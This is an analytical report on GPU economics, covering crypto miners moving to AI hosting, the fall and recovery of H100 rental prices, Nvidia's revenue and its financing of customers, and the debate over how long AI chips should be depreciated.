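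CoreWeave is the best-known company to have made the change. Three commodities traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto to mine Ethereum. In 2019 they renamed it and began renting out GPUs, so it already had a second business by the time of the Merge. Its revenue reached $1.9 billion in 2024, almost all from new data-centre GPUs. Mining gave it experience in buying and running GPUs in bulk, but its old mining cards account for little of its size today.

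Other miners had sites with large power connections, which can take years to get and which AI companies wanted more than old cards. Core Scientific, an American Bitcoin miner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and left bankruptcy in January 2024. That June it agreed to host CoreWeave's GPUs for 12 years, using about 200 megawatts, for an expected $3.5 billion. That is $1.46 million per megawatt per year, or about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour if the equipment ran at full power all the time.

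Bitcoin mining paid much less than the hosting deal for the same power. In June 2024 the network issued 450 bitcoins a day, worth about $65,000 each, to machines that together made about 600 million trillion attempts a second. A fairly efficient machine, using 30 joules per trillion attempts, earned about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the miner had to pay for both the electricity and the machine out of that. Under the hosting deal, CoreWeave pays for the electricity and supplies the GPUs.

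Mining sites needed a lot of work before they could serve AI customers. Miners can put up with hot sheds, weak internet connections and power cuts, while AI customers want liquid cooling, backup power and fast fibre. The land and the power connection are most of what carries over.

### Bitcoin machines and the loans secured on them

Bitcoin's ASICs had no use besides mining, so only other miners would buy them, usually ones with cheaper electricity. A few other coins use Bitcoin's hash function, but they pay miners far too little to keep many machines profitable.

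Alex de Vries and Christian Stoll estimated in 2021 that a Bitcoin machine stays profitable for 1.29 years on average, and that miners were generating 30,700 tonnes of electronic waste a year. They counted a machine as waste once its earnings no longer covered a typical electricity bill, so the waste figure is probably too high. Miners with very cheap power run old machines for much longer, and a later survey by the Cambridge centre found that miners resold, reused or recycled about 87% of the equipment they retired.

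By mid-2022, miners owed about $4 billion on loans secured by their ASICs, according to Luxor, a mining services company. Luxor's price index for efficient machines fell from $119 per trillion attempts a second in May 2021 to about $16 at the end of 2022. When bitcoin's price falls, a miner's income and the resale value of its machines fall together, so the lender's collateral loses value just when the borrower stops paying.

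In November 2022, Iris Energy, an Australian miner, reported that two of its subsidiaries owed $104 million on machines it valued at $65 million to $70 million. The machines were bringing in about $2 million a month after electricity, while the loan payments were $7 million a month. Iris had borrowed through separate companies so that the lender, the New York firm NYDIG, could claim only the machines. At Iris's valuation, NYDIG could expect to recover 62 to 67 cents on the dollar, less the cost of moving and selling the machines.

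NYDIG also lent to two American miners that handed over their machines. In August 2022 Stronghold Digital agreed to give up about 26,200 machines to clear $67.4 million of debt, or about $2,570 per machine. Early the next year Core Scientific gave up about 27,400 to clear $38.6 million, or about $1,410 per machine. Because these deals cancelled the whole debt, the amount NYDIG recovered depended on how much the machines later earned or sold for. NYDIG does not appear to have published those figures.

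Iris kept its sites and power connections and later renamed itself IREN. In November 2025 it signed a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion to supply Microsoft with AI computing.

### Mining returns to rented GPUs in 2026

GPU mining became worthwhile again, at least briefly, in the spring of 2026 with a coin called Pearl. Its puzzle uses the same kind of matrix multiplication as AI, and its promoters claim that miners do useful AI work while earning coins. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, found that the network accepts multiplications of random numbers and that the main mining program showed no sign of containing AI code. Basu estimates that Pearl's miners had the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s, drawing 112 megawatts in total, without doing any useful AI computing.

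Many of Pearl's miners rented their GPUs. On Vast.ai, a GPU rental marketplace, the share of cheap gaming and workstation cards in use rose from 57% to 94%, and their rents rose by 38%. The main mining program had come out on 15 May. Rents for data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which Pearl's miners used much less, rose by 15% over the same period. Basu attributed 15 percentage points of the 38% increase to growing demand for AI and the remaining 23 to Pearl.

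This calculation assumes that without Pearl the two groups' rents would have risen at the same rate. Rents for cheap cards had been flat for six months, so a cause specific to those cards is plausible. But some miners used H100s, which would make the 23-point estimate too low. Demand for cheap cards from small AI users may also have been growing faster, which would make it too high. The 38% is uncertain too, since rents for the five models that Basu lists individually rose by between 31% and 80%, or 49% on average.

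At $0.76 a coin, Pearl was paying out about $1.6 million a day, or $5 for each RTX 3090-equivalent, while renting one cost about $4.80. An RTX 3090 had earned roughly $5 a day from Ethereum in early 2022, though Pearl had far fewer miners to pay. The estimate for Pearl may be too high, since Basu's own test on rented RTX 3090s cost $5.70 over eight hours and earned 1.25 coins, worth $0.95. The coin's price also swung from $0.30 to $1.70 and back to $0.61 in the last ten days of May.

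Basu estimates that people renting cheap cards on Vast.ai paid about $600,000 a year extra. Someone who rented a cheap GPU for 100 hours a month paid $21 instead of $15. Basu calls the extra cost a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that benefits no one, but most of it went to the owners of the GPUs as higher rent. The loss to society is the electricity and the work that researchers could not do.

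## The AI build-out and the fall in rents, 2022–2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks after Ethereum stopped paying miners. It had built the chatbot with A100s, and companies that wanted to catch up sought Nvidia's next data-centre GPU, the H100, which became widely available in 2023. Cheah, the co-founder of a company that sells access to AI models, wrote in the October 2024 article *$2 H100s* that the usual sales pitch was three times the power of an A100 at twice the price.

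### The H100 shortage

In 2023, reported prices for one H100 ranged from $25,000 to more than $40,000. The lower figures were mostly analysts' estimates of what Nvidia charged, and the higher ones were from eBay resellers. Cheah estimated that an H100 installed in a data centre cost its owner $50,000 or more, before electricity and cooling. At $4.70 an hour, the typical rent at launch, an owner who rented it out around the clock took in about $41,000 a year and could recover $50,000 in less than a year and a half.

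Deliveries ran six months late or more, and rents rose above $8 per GPU-hour. Many renters were startups that needed to train a model quickly to raise another round of funding. Renting 1,024 H100s for 30 days costs about $3.5 million at $4.70 an hour and $5.9 million at $8. For a founder hoping to raise $100 million, finishing first was worth the extra $2.4 million.

### Nvidia's revenue changes shape

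The table shows Nvidia's revenue by fiscal year, in billions of dollars, and how quickly AI overtook games. The last three rows come from *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's annual accounts.

| Fiscal year (ends in January) | Data centre | Gaming | Total | Data-centre share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 26.9 | 39% |
| 2023 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 27.0 | 56% |
| 2024 | 47.5 | 10.4 | 60.9 | 78% |
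| 2025 | 115.2 | 11.4 | 130.5 | 88% |
| 2026 | 193.7 | 16.0 | 215.9 | 90% |

Nvidia's gaming revenue in fiscal 2026 was 29% above its level at the peak of the pandemic shortage, while its data-centre revenue had grown eighteenfold over the same period. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion out of a total of $115.8 billion, ten times what data centres earned in the whole of fiscal 2022. The gaming column stops in January 2026 because Nvidia now reports only two categories and groups gaming with cars and other devices, as Our World in Data notes.

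Much of this money comes from the hyperscalers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. These figures include warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, so not all of the money is for AI.

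The spending is large enough to show up in national statistics. US purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a paper by three Bank of Italy economists.

### From $8 an hour to $2

The rent on an H100 fell while Nvidia's sales were rising. No single published series covers the whole period. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, has collected early list prices, and *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) gives readings from an index run by the data firm Silicon Data.

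| Date | Rent per H100-hour | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | about $7.50 and $11 | List prices at Amazon and Google | IntuitionLabs |
| 2023 peak | above $8 | Going rate during the shortage | Cheah |
| Late 2023 | $6.62 | SemiAnalysis index of spot contracts | IntuitionLabs |
| Early 2024 | about $2.85 | Price at several providers | Cheah |
| August 2024 | $1 to $2 | Auctions of a few GPUs for days or weeks | Cheah |
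| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis index of one-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| 17 December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index | Princeton CITP |

A drop from $8 to $2.10 is 74%, but that compares the going rate in a panic with an index average two years later. Cheah's price for early 2024 is also lower than the Silicon Data reading for that September, although rents fell through the year. Prices also varied widely between providers on the same day. In March 2025 the cloud company Lambda charged $2.99 an hour for an H100 without a contract, and its competitor Nebius charged half that, according to *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), a guide published by SemiAnalysis.

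The Silicon Data index on its own is a safer guide. It fell 23% in the nine months to June 2025 and another 11% in the following six, so the decline was slowing by the end of the year. Big cloud providers tend to change their list prices later than the rest of the market. Crosley reports that Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025, after smaller companies had been undercutting it for more than a year.

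### Why rents fell

New supply was probably the main cause of the fall in rents at first. Shipments delayed in 2023 arrived in 2024, when production had also increased. Patel and colleagues counted more than 100 companies renting out GPUs by March 2025, and these companies were mostly competing for the same customers.

Some of the extra supply came from startups that had given up training models from scratch and sublet their GPUs through online marketplaces. They had signed contracts for three to five years at $4 an hour or more, often paying at least half in advance, to get to the front of the queue. Then Meta and others released capable models, such as Llama 3, that anyone could download and adapt. Adapting a model usually takes one server with eight GPUs, whereas training even a small one from scratch takes at least 16 servers. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world still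 wanted clusters of that size, and that more than 50 such clusters existed.

A startup in that position will accept a very low price. Suppose it has reserved 128 H100s at $4 an hour each, which costs $4.5 million a year, and no longer needs them. Subletting them at $1.50 an hour brings in $1.7 million a year, so the startup loses $2.8 million instead of the full $4.5 million. The shutdown rule sets no floor here, because the startup's contract already covers power and space, so any rent above zero reduces its loss.

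Newer chips limited how much an H100 could rent for. Patel and colleagues calculated that an H100 would have to rent for $0.98 an hour to compete with a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, at $2.20. Those prices imply that the GB200 does about 2.2 times as much useful work in an hour. Jensen Huang said in March 2025 that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. But Blackwell was only starting to ship in 2024, when rents fell most steeply, so it could explain those falls only if customers were holding off to wait for it. It better explains the slower decline in 2025.

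H100 owners also faced competition from cheaper chips for running small models. Nvidia's L40S offered a third of the H100's performance for a fifth of the price, and AMD's chips were catching up. Cheah writes that former mining cards had been flooding the rental market. Most were useless for training, but they could run models with fewer than 10 billion parameters reasonably well.

### A bust, or cheaper computing?

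Many people read the falling rents as the start of a collapse. The investor David Cahn, quoted by Willison, argued in mid-2024 that GPU computing was "increasingly turning into a commodity, metered per hour". A GPU cloud, like an airline, has high fixed costs and low running costs. Cahn argued that such companies nearly always cut prices until they cover only the cost of one more sale, unless the market has a monopoly or a small group of dominant sellers.

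Cheah calculated the return for a new buyer, assuming that an H100 lasts five years and that its rent falls by half over that time. If the rent starts at $1.65 an hour, it averages about $1.24 over 43,800 hours and brings in $54,000, which roughly covers the $50,000 the machine cost and leaves little for electricity. The buyer loses money if the rent starts below $1.65, and Cheah thought the buyer would do better in the stock market if it starts below $2.85. Both thresholds assume that someone rents the GPU for every hour of the five years, which is optimistic.

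By December 2025, Princeton CITP was arguing that rents for the H100 and A100 had "collapsed to their OpEx + a small margin", meaning little more than the running cost. This seems inconsistent with the A100 rent of $1.35 given in the same note, which is more than three times Zeoli's estimate of about $0.40 for the chip's running cost. Even if the true cost were double that, owners would still have had a wide margin and no reason to switch anything off. The falling rents were a problem for anyone who had paid 2023 prices, and they started an argument about how many years companies should spread the cost of their chips over.

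Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave the opposite reading in March 2025. They called the fall in H100 rents a "reasonable and logical decline" as supply caught up, and said their model had predicted it a year earlier to within 2% to 3%. On this view, rent on an ageing chip should fall even when business is good. SemiAnalysis sells the model to investors, so it has a reason to advertise the model's accuracy.

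Sales support this view. When mining collapsed in 2018 and 2022, card prices and Nvidia's gaming revenue both fell within a few quarters. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, H100 rents fell by more than half while Nvidia's data-centre revenue quadrupled, as happens when demand is growing but supply is growing faster. Rising sales alone do not prove that a market is healthy, because Nvidia also had a record gaming quarter in early 2022, months after card prices had started falling. But gaming sales held up for only a few months after prices started falling, whereas data-centre revenue kept growing for about two years while H100 rents fell.

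On 19 November 2025 Huang announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (NVIDIA (2025)), a month after SemiAnalysis recorded its lowest one-year H100 rent. Both can be true, because "sold out" describes how many GPUs are in use, and GPU clouds had been cutting prices to keep every machine busy. Rents began rising in December. *H100 prices are melting UP*, published by Latent Space, which had also published Cheah's article, acknowledged that the slump "did not last".

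### A prize that can grow

Ethereum's miners shared a fixed daily payout, but a new GPU running an AI model produces more tokens that customers may pay for. If AI companies double their computing power, they can answer twice as many requests, and their total income rises as long as the price of an answer falls by less than half.

In the short run, the market for renting AI GPUs works much like Ethereum mining did. The number of customers is limited, so each additional H100 offered for rent pushes down the price of the others, as H100 owners found in 2024. Over months, however, cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile, whereas a fall in mining income never made Ethereum issue more coins.

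How much revenue grows depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) puts the price of a million output tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 at about $60 in early 2023 and less than $1.50 two years later. To keep revenue level at that price, customers have to buy 40 times as many tokens, and they have bought far more. The paper cites an estimate that sales of AI models through programming interfaces passed $10 billion in 2024 and were at least doubling every year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in the next quarter, according to SemiAnalysis.

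Still, $10 billion is less than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for roughly the same year. The figure leaves out subscriptions such as ChatGPT's and the AI that companies use in their own products, but GPU buyers were clearly spending more on the expectation of future sales than on the strength of current ones. Some of the growth may also depend on prices that cannot last, since Xing argues that AI companies with spare capacity were selling tokens for less than they cost to produce.

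The Bank of Italy economists are more optimistic. They estimate that new AI data centres could add about as much to US GDP over the following quarters as the spending on them had so far. The estimate holds utilisation and prices at their 2025 levels. It also relies on GPU rental prices, and counts rent that AI labs pay with investors' money the same as rent they pay out of sales.

### Whose money is it?

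The labs that do most to drive demand for GPUs have been spending more than they earn. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 while projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to an editor's note on Cheah's article. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing from clouds, so part of that demand lasts only as long as investors keep funding the labs.

A small bust of this kind has already happened. In 2024 investors sharply cut their funding for new companies that wanted to train models, and demand for medium-sized H100 clusters fell as a result. The market absorbed the loss because bigger buyers were expanding, but losing one of the biggest buyers would be much harder to absorb.

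Nvidia's largest direct customer accounted for 13% of its revenue in fiscal 2024, and its top two accounted for 22% and 14% in fiscal 2026. In the first half of fiscal 2027 the top three accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%, according to Hudson Labs. But Nvidia's direct customers include companies that assemble servers for others, so a change in these shares may only reflect a cloud company switching assemblers.

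Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Everyone else, including neoclouds and industrial companies, spent $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier. By subtraction, spending by hyperscalers grew about 71%. Nvidia is therefore coming to depend less on a few giants and more on companies with weaker finances.

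### Nvidia invests in its customers

Nvidia has been helping some of those companies pay. Most of the figures below come from the quarterly report it filed in August 2026, but the first comes from Osmonbekov (2026), *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*.

| Support | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shares bought in AI companies, nine months to October 2026 | $58.1 billion |
| Further share purchases promised, July 2026 | $25 billion |
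| Promises to rent computing from AI clouds, July 2026 | $36 billion |
| Guarantees on data-centre leases for an OpenAI affiliate, August 2026 | up to $105 billion |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds, July 2026 | up to $3.5 billion |

Nvidia's $36 billion in commitments to rent computing from AI clouds that buy its machines protects those clouds against a fall in rents. If a cloud finds a customer who will pay more, it can stop supplying Nvidia and supply that customer instead. If rents collapse, Nvidia has to pay for the capacity. Nvidia had also committed $29 billion to cloud computing for its own research. In January 2023, its commitments to rent computing of any kind totaled only $2.23 billion.

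If OpenAI's affiliate defaults, the largest guarantee covers part of the rent and power bills for about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres in Ohio. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect as each of nine phases opens, the first in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, so the $105 billion does not account for any of Nvidia's sales so far.

Nvidia funds companies that then buy its chips, which critics call a circular flow of money. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026) that this makes it harder to tell how much demand there would be without Nvidia's support.

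Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to October 2026 was about $294 billion. If all of the $58.1 billion it spent on shares had come back as orders, they would account for about a fifth of that revenue. The share that came back directly is surely lower, because some of the companies spend the money on salaries or other suppliers. However, a startup with Nvidia as a shareholder can borrow more from others and may spend the loan on GPUs too, so the indirect effect could be larger than the direct one.

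The arrangement also concentrates Nvidia's risk. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov calls the company "double exposed" because a slowdown would cut both its chip sales and the value of its shares in customers. Lenders to Bitcoin miners had the same problem in 2022.

Slower payment is weaker evidence of trouble. Nvidia's customers took 60 days to pay in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45, which Tunguz, an investor, attributes to buyers who need financing. But Nvidia reports giving longer terms, from 90 days up to a year, to investment-grade customers buying for large projects. The extra 15 days may therefore come mainly from its most creditworthy buyers.

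In November 2026 Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting, though the exact focus is not publicly known. That spring, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had reportedly questioned how the company chose which startups' loans to back and how it valued its guarantees. On 17 November she told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support.

### Contracts in place of shop shelves

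Cryptocurrency miners could stop buying cards overnight, and Nvidia would find out when retailers stopped ordering. AI customers usually commit for longer. Most GPU rentals run for at least six months, according to SemiAnalysis, and AI labs sign four- or five-year contracts for very large clusters. A neocloud can borrow against such a contract to buy the GPUs. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the computing on to a lab, so the lender relies on the hyperscaler's credit instead of the lab's.

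Some of this caution came from experience with cryptocurrency mining. Cheah says older providers had lost money when GPU rents crashed after the mining booms, so in 2023 they insisted on commitments of three to five years, with 50% to 100% paid in advance.

Long-term contracts move the risk of falling rents from the provider to the tenant. When rents fell, a provider that had locked in $4 an hour for three years was protected and its tenant took the loss, but only as long as the tenant could pay. If a lab runs out of funding in the second year of a five-year contract, the provider has to rent out the GPUs again at whatever price the next customer will offer.

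Nvidia has made long commitments of its own. In May 2022, just before its inventory charges, its supply commitments were a little more than one quarter's revenue. By November 2026 they had reached $390 billion, or more than three quarters' revenue, according to secwatch.observer. The July total of $279 billion covered several years of supply. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, sometimes at a cost, but it now depends on demand holding up much further into the future than in 2022.

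Nvidia knows more about who buys its GPUs than it did during the mining booms, because data-centre GPUs go to server makers and clouds that place large orders, and few sit in shops. But it may not know whether the final customer is using them. In 2024, startups sublet H100s they had reserved. As with cards held in a warehouse, Nvidia had already counted the sale, and the capacity came back to the market later at a lower price.

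Nvidia also cannot always tell where its chips end up. It sorts revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, and warns that the final users may be elsewhere. It estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for users in the United States and Europe. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China, according to AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026).

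## The dispute over how long AI chips last, and the record of older ones

By the end of 2025, renting an H100 for an hour cost about a quarter of what it had at the peak of the 2023 shortage, and some investors doubted that the machines were worth what their owners' accounts showed. On 10 November 2025 Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the big cloud companies of overstating how long their chips last, which makes each year's profit look higher. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

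### How large the effect could be

Burry argued that Nvidia releases better chips every two or three years, so a company should not expect to use one for five or six years.

Burry's figure of $176 billion is easy to reach if chips last only three years. Chips bought for $100 billion cost $33.3 billion a year when the expense is spread over three years, or $16.7 billion a year over six, so after three years the six-year schedule leaves $50 billion still to be charged. About $350 billion of chips, all bought at the start of 2026, would therefore produce Burry's figure by the end of 2028. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026 alone, though part of that is for buildings.

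The companies would still have to charge the missing $176 billion after 2028. Profits would look too high now and too low later, which matters to anyone who values a share on this year's profit.

### What the companies assume

The table shows how many years each company has allowed for its servers, as given in its annual reports.

| Company | Before the changes | Changes | Life after the latest change |
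|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 | 4 (2020), 5 (2022), 6 (2024), back to 5 for some equipment (2025) | 5 or 6 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 4 (2020), 6 (2022) | 6 |
| Alphabet | 3 | 4 (2021), 6 (2023) | 6 |
| Meta | 4 | 5, in two steps (from 2022), 5.5 (2025) | 5.5 |
| Oracle | 4 | 5 (fiscal 2023), 6 (fiscal 2025) | 6 |
| CoreWeave | – | 6 since 2023 | 6 |

Some smaller companies are more cautious. Damien Lucas, the chief executive of the French cloud company Scaleway, assumes three years, according to ARPU.

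Amazon attributed its 2025 cut to the faster pace of development in AI. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, expected the shorter life to reduce that year's operating income by about $700 million. Usvyatsky, who writes about accounting, found in the company's quarterly report that the change had reduced net income by $677 million in the first nine months. Because that figure is after tax and excludes the last quarter, the full-year effect on operating income was probably well above the forecast. Amazon also took charges of about $920 million for equipment it retired early.

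Meta lengthened the useful lives it assigns to its hardware in the same few weeks, and some critics treat the contrast as evidence that managers choose whatever number suits them. Cooper disagrees. Under accounting rules, a machine's useful life is how long its owner expects to use it, and owners have different plans.

The resale value a company expects can also narrow the gap. Suppose one company buys a chip for $30,000 and expects to sell it for $12,000 after three years. It should record depreciation of $6,000 a year. Another company that keeps the same chip for six years and expects no resale value should record $5,000 a year, only a sixth less, even though it uses the chip for twice as long.

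### How honest estimates can still mislead

Cooper is more worried about two features of US accounting rules. One is that a company can depreciate a large asset as a whole, whereas international rules would require it to depreciate the parts separately. In a $100,000 system, for example, $60,000 of parts might last three years and $40,000 of parts eight. If the company depreciates them separately, the charge is $25,000 a year for the first three years, compared with about $18,200 a year if it depreciates the whole system over five and a half years.

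The other is that a company that changes its estimate does not correct the profits it has already reported. If it expects a $60,000 machine to last six years, it charges $10,000 a year. If it decides after three years that the machine will last only four, it charges the remaining $30,000 in the fourth year. Burry's critics point out that an owner who overestimates a machine's life will eventually have to admit it, as Amazon did with its early retirements, but investors may have paid too much for the shares by then.

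Write-downs don't reliably give an earlier warning. Rajgopal explains that under US rules a company writes equipment down only if the total cash it expects from the equipment, with no discount for cash that arrives later, is less than the equipment's value on the books. The test usually covers groups of machines, so cash expected from good ones can make up for a shortfall on bad ones. A chip can earn a poor return for years without being written down.

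### The case for a long life

Defenders of long depreciation schedules argue that a chip moves to less demanding jobs as it ages. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* gives the example of an A100 bought in 2021 to train models, which moves in 2024 to answering requests that need a quick reply and by 2026 to bulk work where speed matters less. On this view, the chip remains worth running for six or seven years.

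Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told CNBC in November 2025 that all the company's A100s were booked. He also said that when a batch of H100s came back at the end of a contract, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again for 95% of the original price.

That batch is weaker evidence than it seems. One-year H100 contracts averaged about $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's index, so either the original price was about $1.80, which was low for 2023, or the new customer paid well above the market rate. CoreWeave also chose which batch to describe. A more recent deal is better evidence. In August 2026, according to Zeoli, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

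The research firm Alpine Macro gave three more reasons, according to Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*:

- Better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.
- Demand for inference is growing, and for inference a larger number of old chips can often replace a few new ones. Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old chips of its own design at full capacity.
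- China cannot get enough AI chips, and its black market will absorb old ones.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also pointed to software improvements when he answered Burry's criticism on 18 November 2026. But these often help new chips too, so an old chip may do more work without becoming more competitive. The Chinese black market is a poor basis for a public company's accounts, because an American company could not lawfully plan to sell there. Full use is also weak evidence of a chip's value, since an owner can fill a machine by charging little enough. Demand for inference is the strongest of the three arguments, but it holds only if demand grows faster than the supply of better chips.

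### Kshirsagar's three conditions

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton CITP, replied in December 2025 that resale could justify five- or six-year lives only if three things were true.

Finding second uses for old AI chips would require enough buyers. Nvidia sells far more data-centre chips than the market for old ones has ever handled, and most businesses rent AI computing instead of running their own. Past experience doesn't show whether there would be enough buyers, because the V100s that clouds have been retiring date from before the AI boom, when Nvidia sold far fewer data-centre chips, and nobody has yet tried to find second uses for millions of H100s at the same time.

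New chips would also have to arrive slowly enough for the old ones to be put to other uses. Kshirsagar compares Nvidia's releases to Tesla's price cuts, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year. Few people will pay much for an old car when a new one costs little more. The comparison leaves out shortages, when a customer may not be able to get a new chip at any price.

Finally, rents on old chips would have to hold up, and Kshirsagar took the low rents of December 2025 as evidence that they had not. This was his most testable point, and it has proved the weakest, because one-year H100 rents rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. He also cited data showing that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were about 25 times as efficient as older ones. If that held for ordinary work, an H100 competing with a Blackwell chip that rented for $2.20 an hour would have rented for about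 9 cents an hour.

### An H100 in its fourth year

Brightman (2026), in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, estimated in April 2026 that an H100 loses money in its fourth year. He assumed that customers rent it for 60% of the year, or 5,256 hours. From the rent he subtracted the running cost, and a fifth of the purchase price, and 8% of the chip's remaining book value for the money tied up in it. In its second year the H100 made $36,000, a return of 137%. In its fourth it lost a little over $4,400, a return of minus 34%, according to Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*.

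These figures are enough to reconstruct the estimate:

1. A loss of $4,400 that equals 34% of book value means a book value of about $13,000.
2. After three years of a five-year schedule, two-fifths of the price is left, so the chip cost about $32,500.
3. Depreciation is then $6,500 a year, and the 8% charge is about $1,000.
4. At a rent of $1 an hour, the highest that fits Brightman's description of early 2026, the chip brought in about $5,300. With a loss of $4,400, its total cost was about $9,700.
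5. That leaves about $2,100 for running costs, or 40 cents for each rented hour, which matches Zeoli's figure for an A100.

At these costs, the chip breaks even at about $1.84 an hour. Brightman took his rent of less than $1 from the spot market, where customers rent without a contract, and he noted that index prices had been between $2 and $3 in December 2025. At the one-year contract rate of $2.35 in March 2026, the same chip would have made about $2,700 in its fourth year. The estimate's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes an unusually low rent. It will be right if rents return to that level.

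Brightman accepts that a chip in its fourth year still covers its running cost, but he calculates that if chips last three years, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion that the biggest cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026 would add to their equipment. The rest would replace what they already had.

### When the money arrives

Zeoli accepts a six-year life but thinks companies should charge more of the cost to the early years. His example is an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. It is rented 70% of the time and costs $0.40 an hour to run. He uses actual spot rents for the first three years and assumes $2.35 an hour for the rest.

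The table shows the cash left after running costs, then the profit under two depreciation schedules. Straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year. Sum-of-the-years'-digits depreciation charges 6/21 of the price in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth.

| Year | Cash after running costs | Profit, straight line | Profit, sum of the years' digits |
|---|---|---|---|
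| 1 | $32,500 | $25,800 | $21,100 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $11,100 | $8,300 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $8,000 | $7,100 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $5,300 | $6,300 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $5,300 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $5,300 | $10,100 |

Zeoli prefers the second method because its charges fall as the cash does, but it isn't clearly better here. Under it, profit rises by more than half between years four and six, even though the chip earns the same cash in each of those years. Much of the imbalance comes from the first year, when the shortage pushed rents up. An H100 bought in 2025 missed those high rents, so for later purchases the case for heavy early charges depends on how fast rents fall from now on.

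Growth makes the problem larger, because most chips in a fast-growing fleet are young and earning their highest rents, while each carries the same depreciation charge as an old one. Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation equals 29% of the cash from a fleet growing by 75% a year, and 40% of the cash from one that has stopped growing. A company could therefore lose about ten points of profit margin by slowing its purchases, even if every chip kept working.

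### How often the chips fail

Much of the pessimism about how long AI chips physically last goes back to one anonymous remark. In 2024 a technology investor posted a quotation, attributed to an architect at Alphabet, that GPUs in AI data centres survive one to two years, or three at most. Tom's Hardware repeated it in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* but said it could not verify the speaker. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* later cited the remark as evidence that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years.

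Measurements from real machines are much more reassuring. The yearly rates below are approximate because each operator counted something slightly different.

| Machine | GPUs | Period | What operators recorded | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 19,319 older GPUs | 2012–2019 | 4,220 with one of the two main faults | about 4% |
| Summit | 27,756 V100s | 5.5 years | 0.4% had a serious memory error | under 0.1% |
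| Delta | 448 A100s | about 2.5 years | 4 replaced | 0.36% |
| Delta | 608 H100s | about 5 months | 2 replaced | 0.82% |

The Titan counts come from Min and colleagues. The figures for Summit, another Oak Ridge supercomputer, and the Delta replacement rates come from Zeoli. I calculated Titan's failure rate by dividing its failures by the more than 100,000 years of combined GPU use that Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports.

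Titan is the outlier, and its faults look specific to it. Its GPUs needed three rounds of repair, two for mechanical assembly and one for the circuit boards. Off-the-bus failures, in which the computer loses contact with the GPU, were most common at around three and a half years. The Delta figure for H100s is based on only two failures, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3% a year. Even at 3% a year, more than 80% of the chips would still work after six years if the rate did not rise with age.

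Another common figure, a 9% yearly failure rate for H100s, comes from a misreading. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. GPUs or their memory caused 220 of them, or about nine a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli points out that these were interruptions, and that a restart fixes most such faults.

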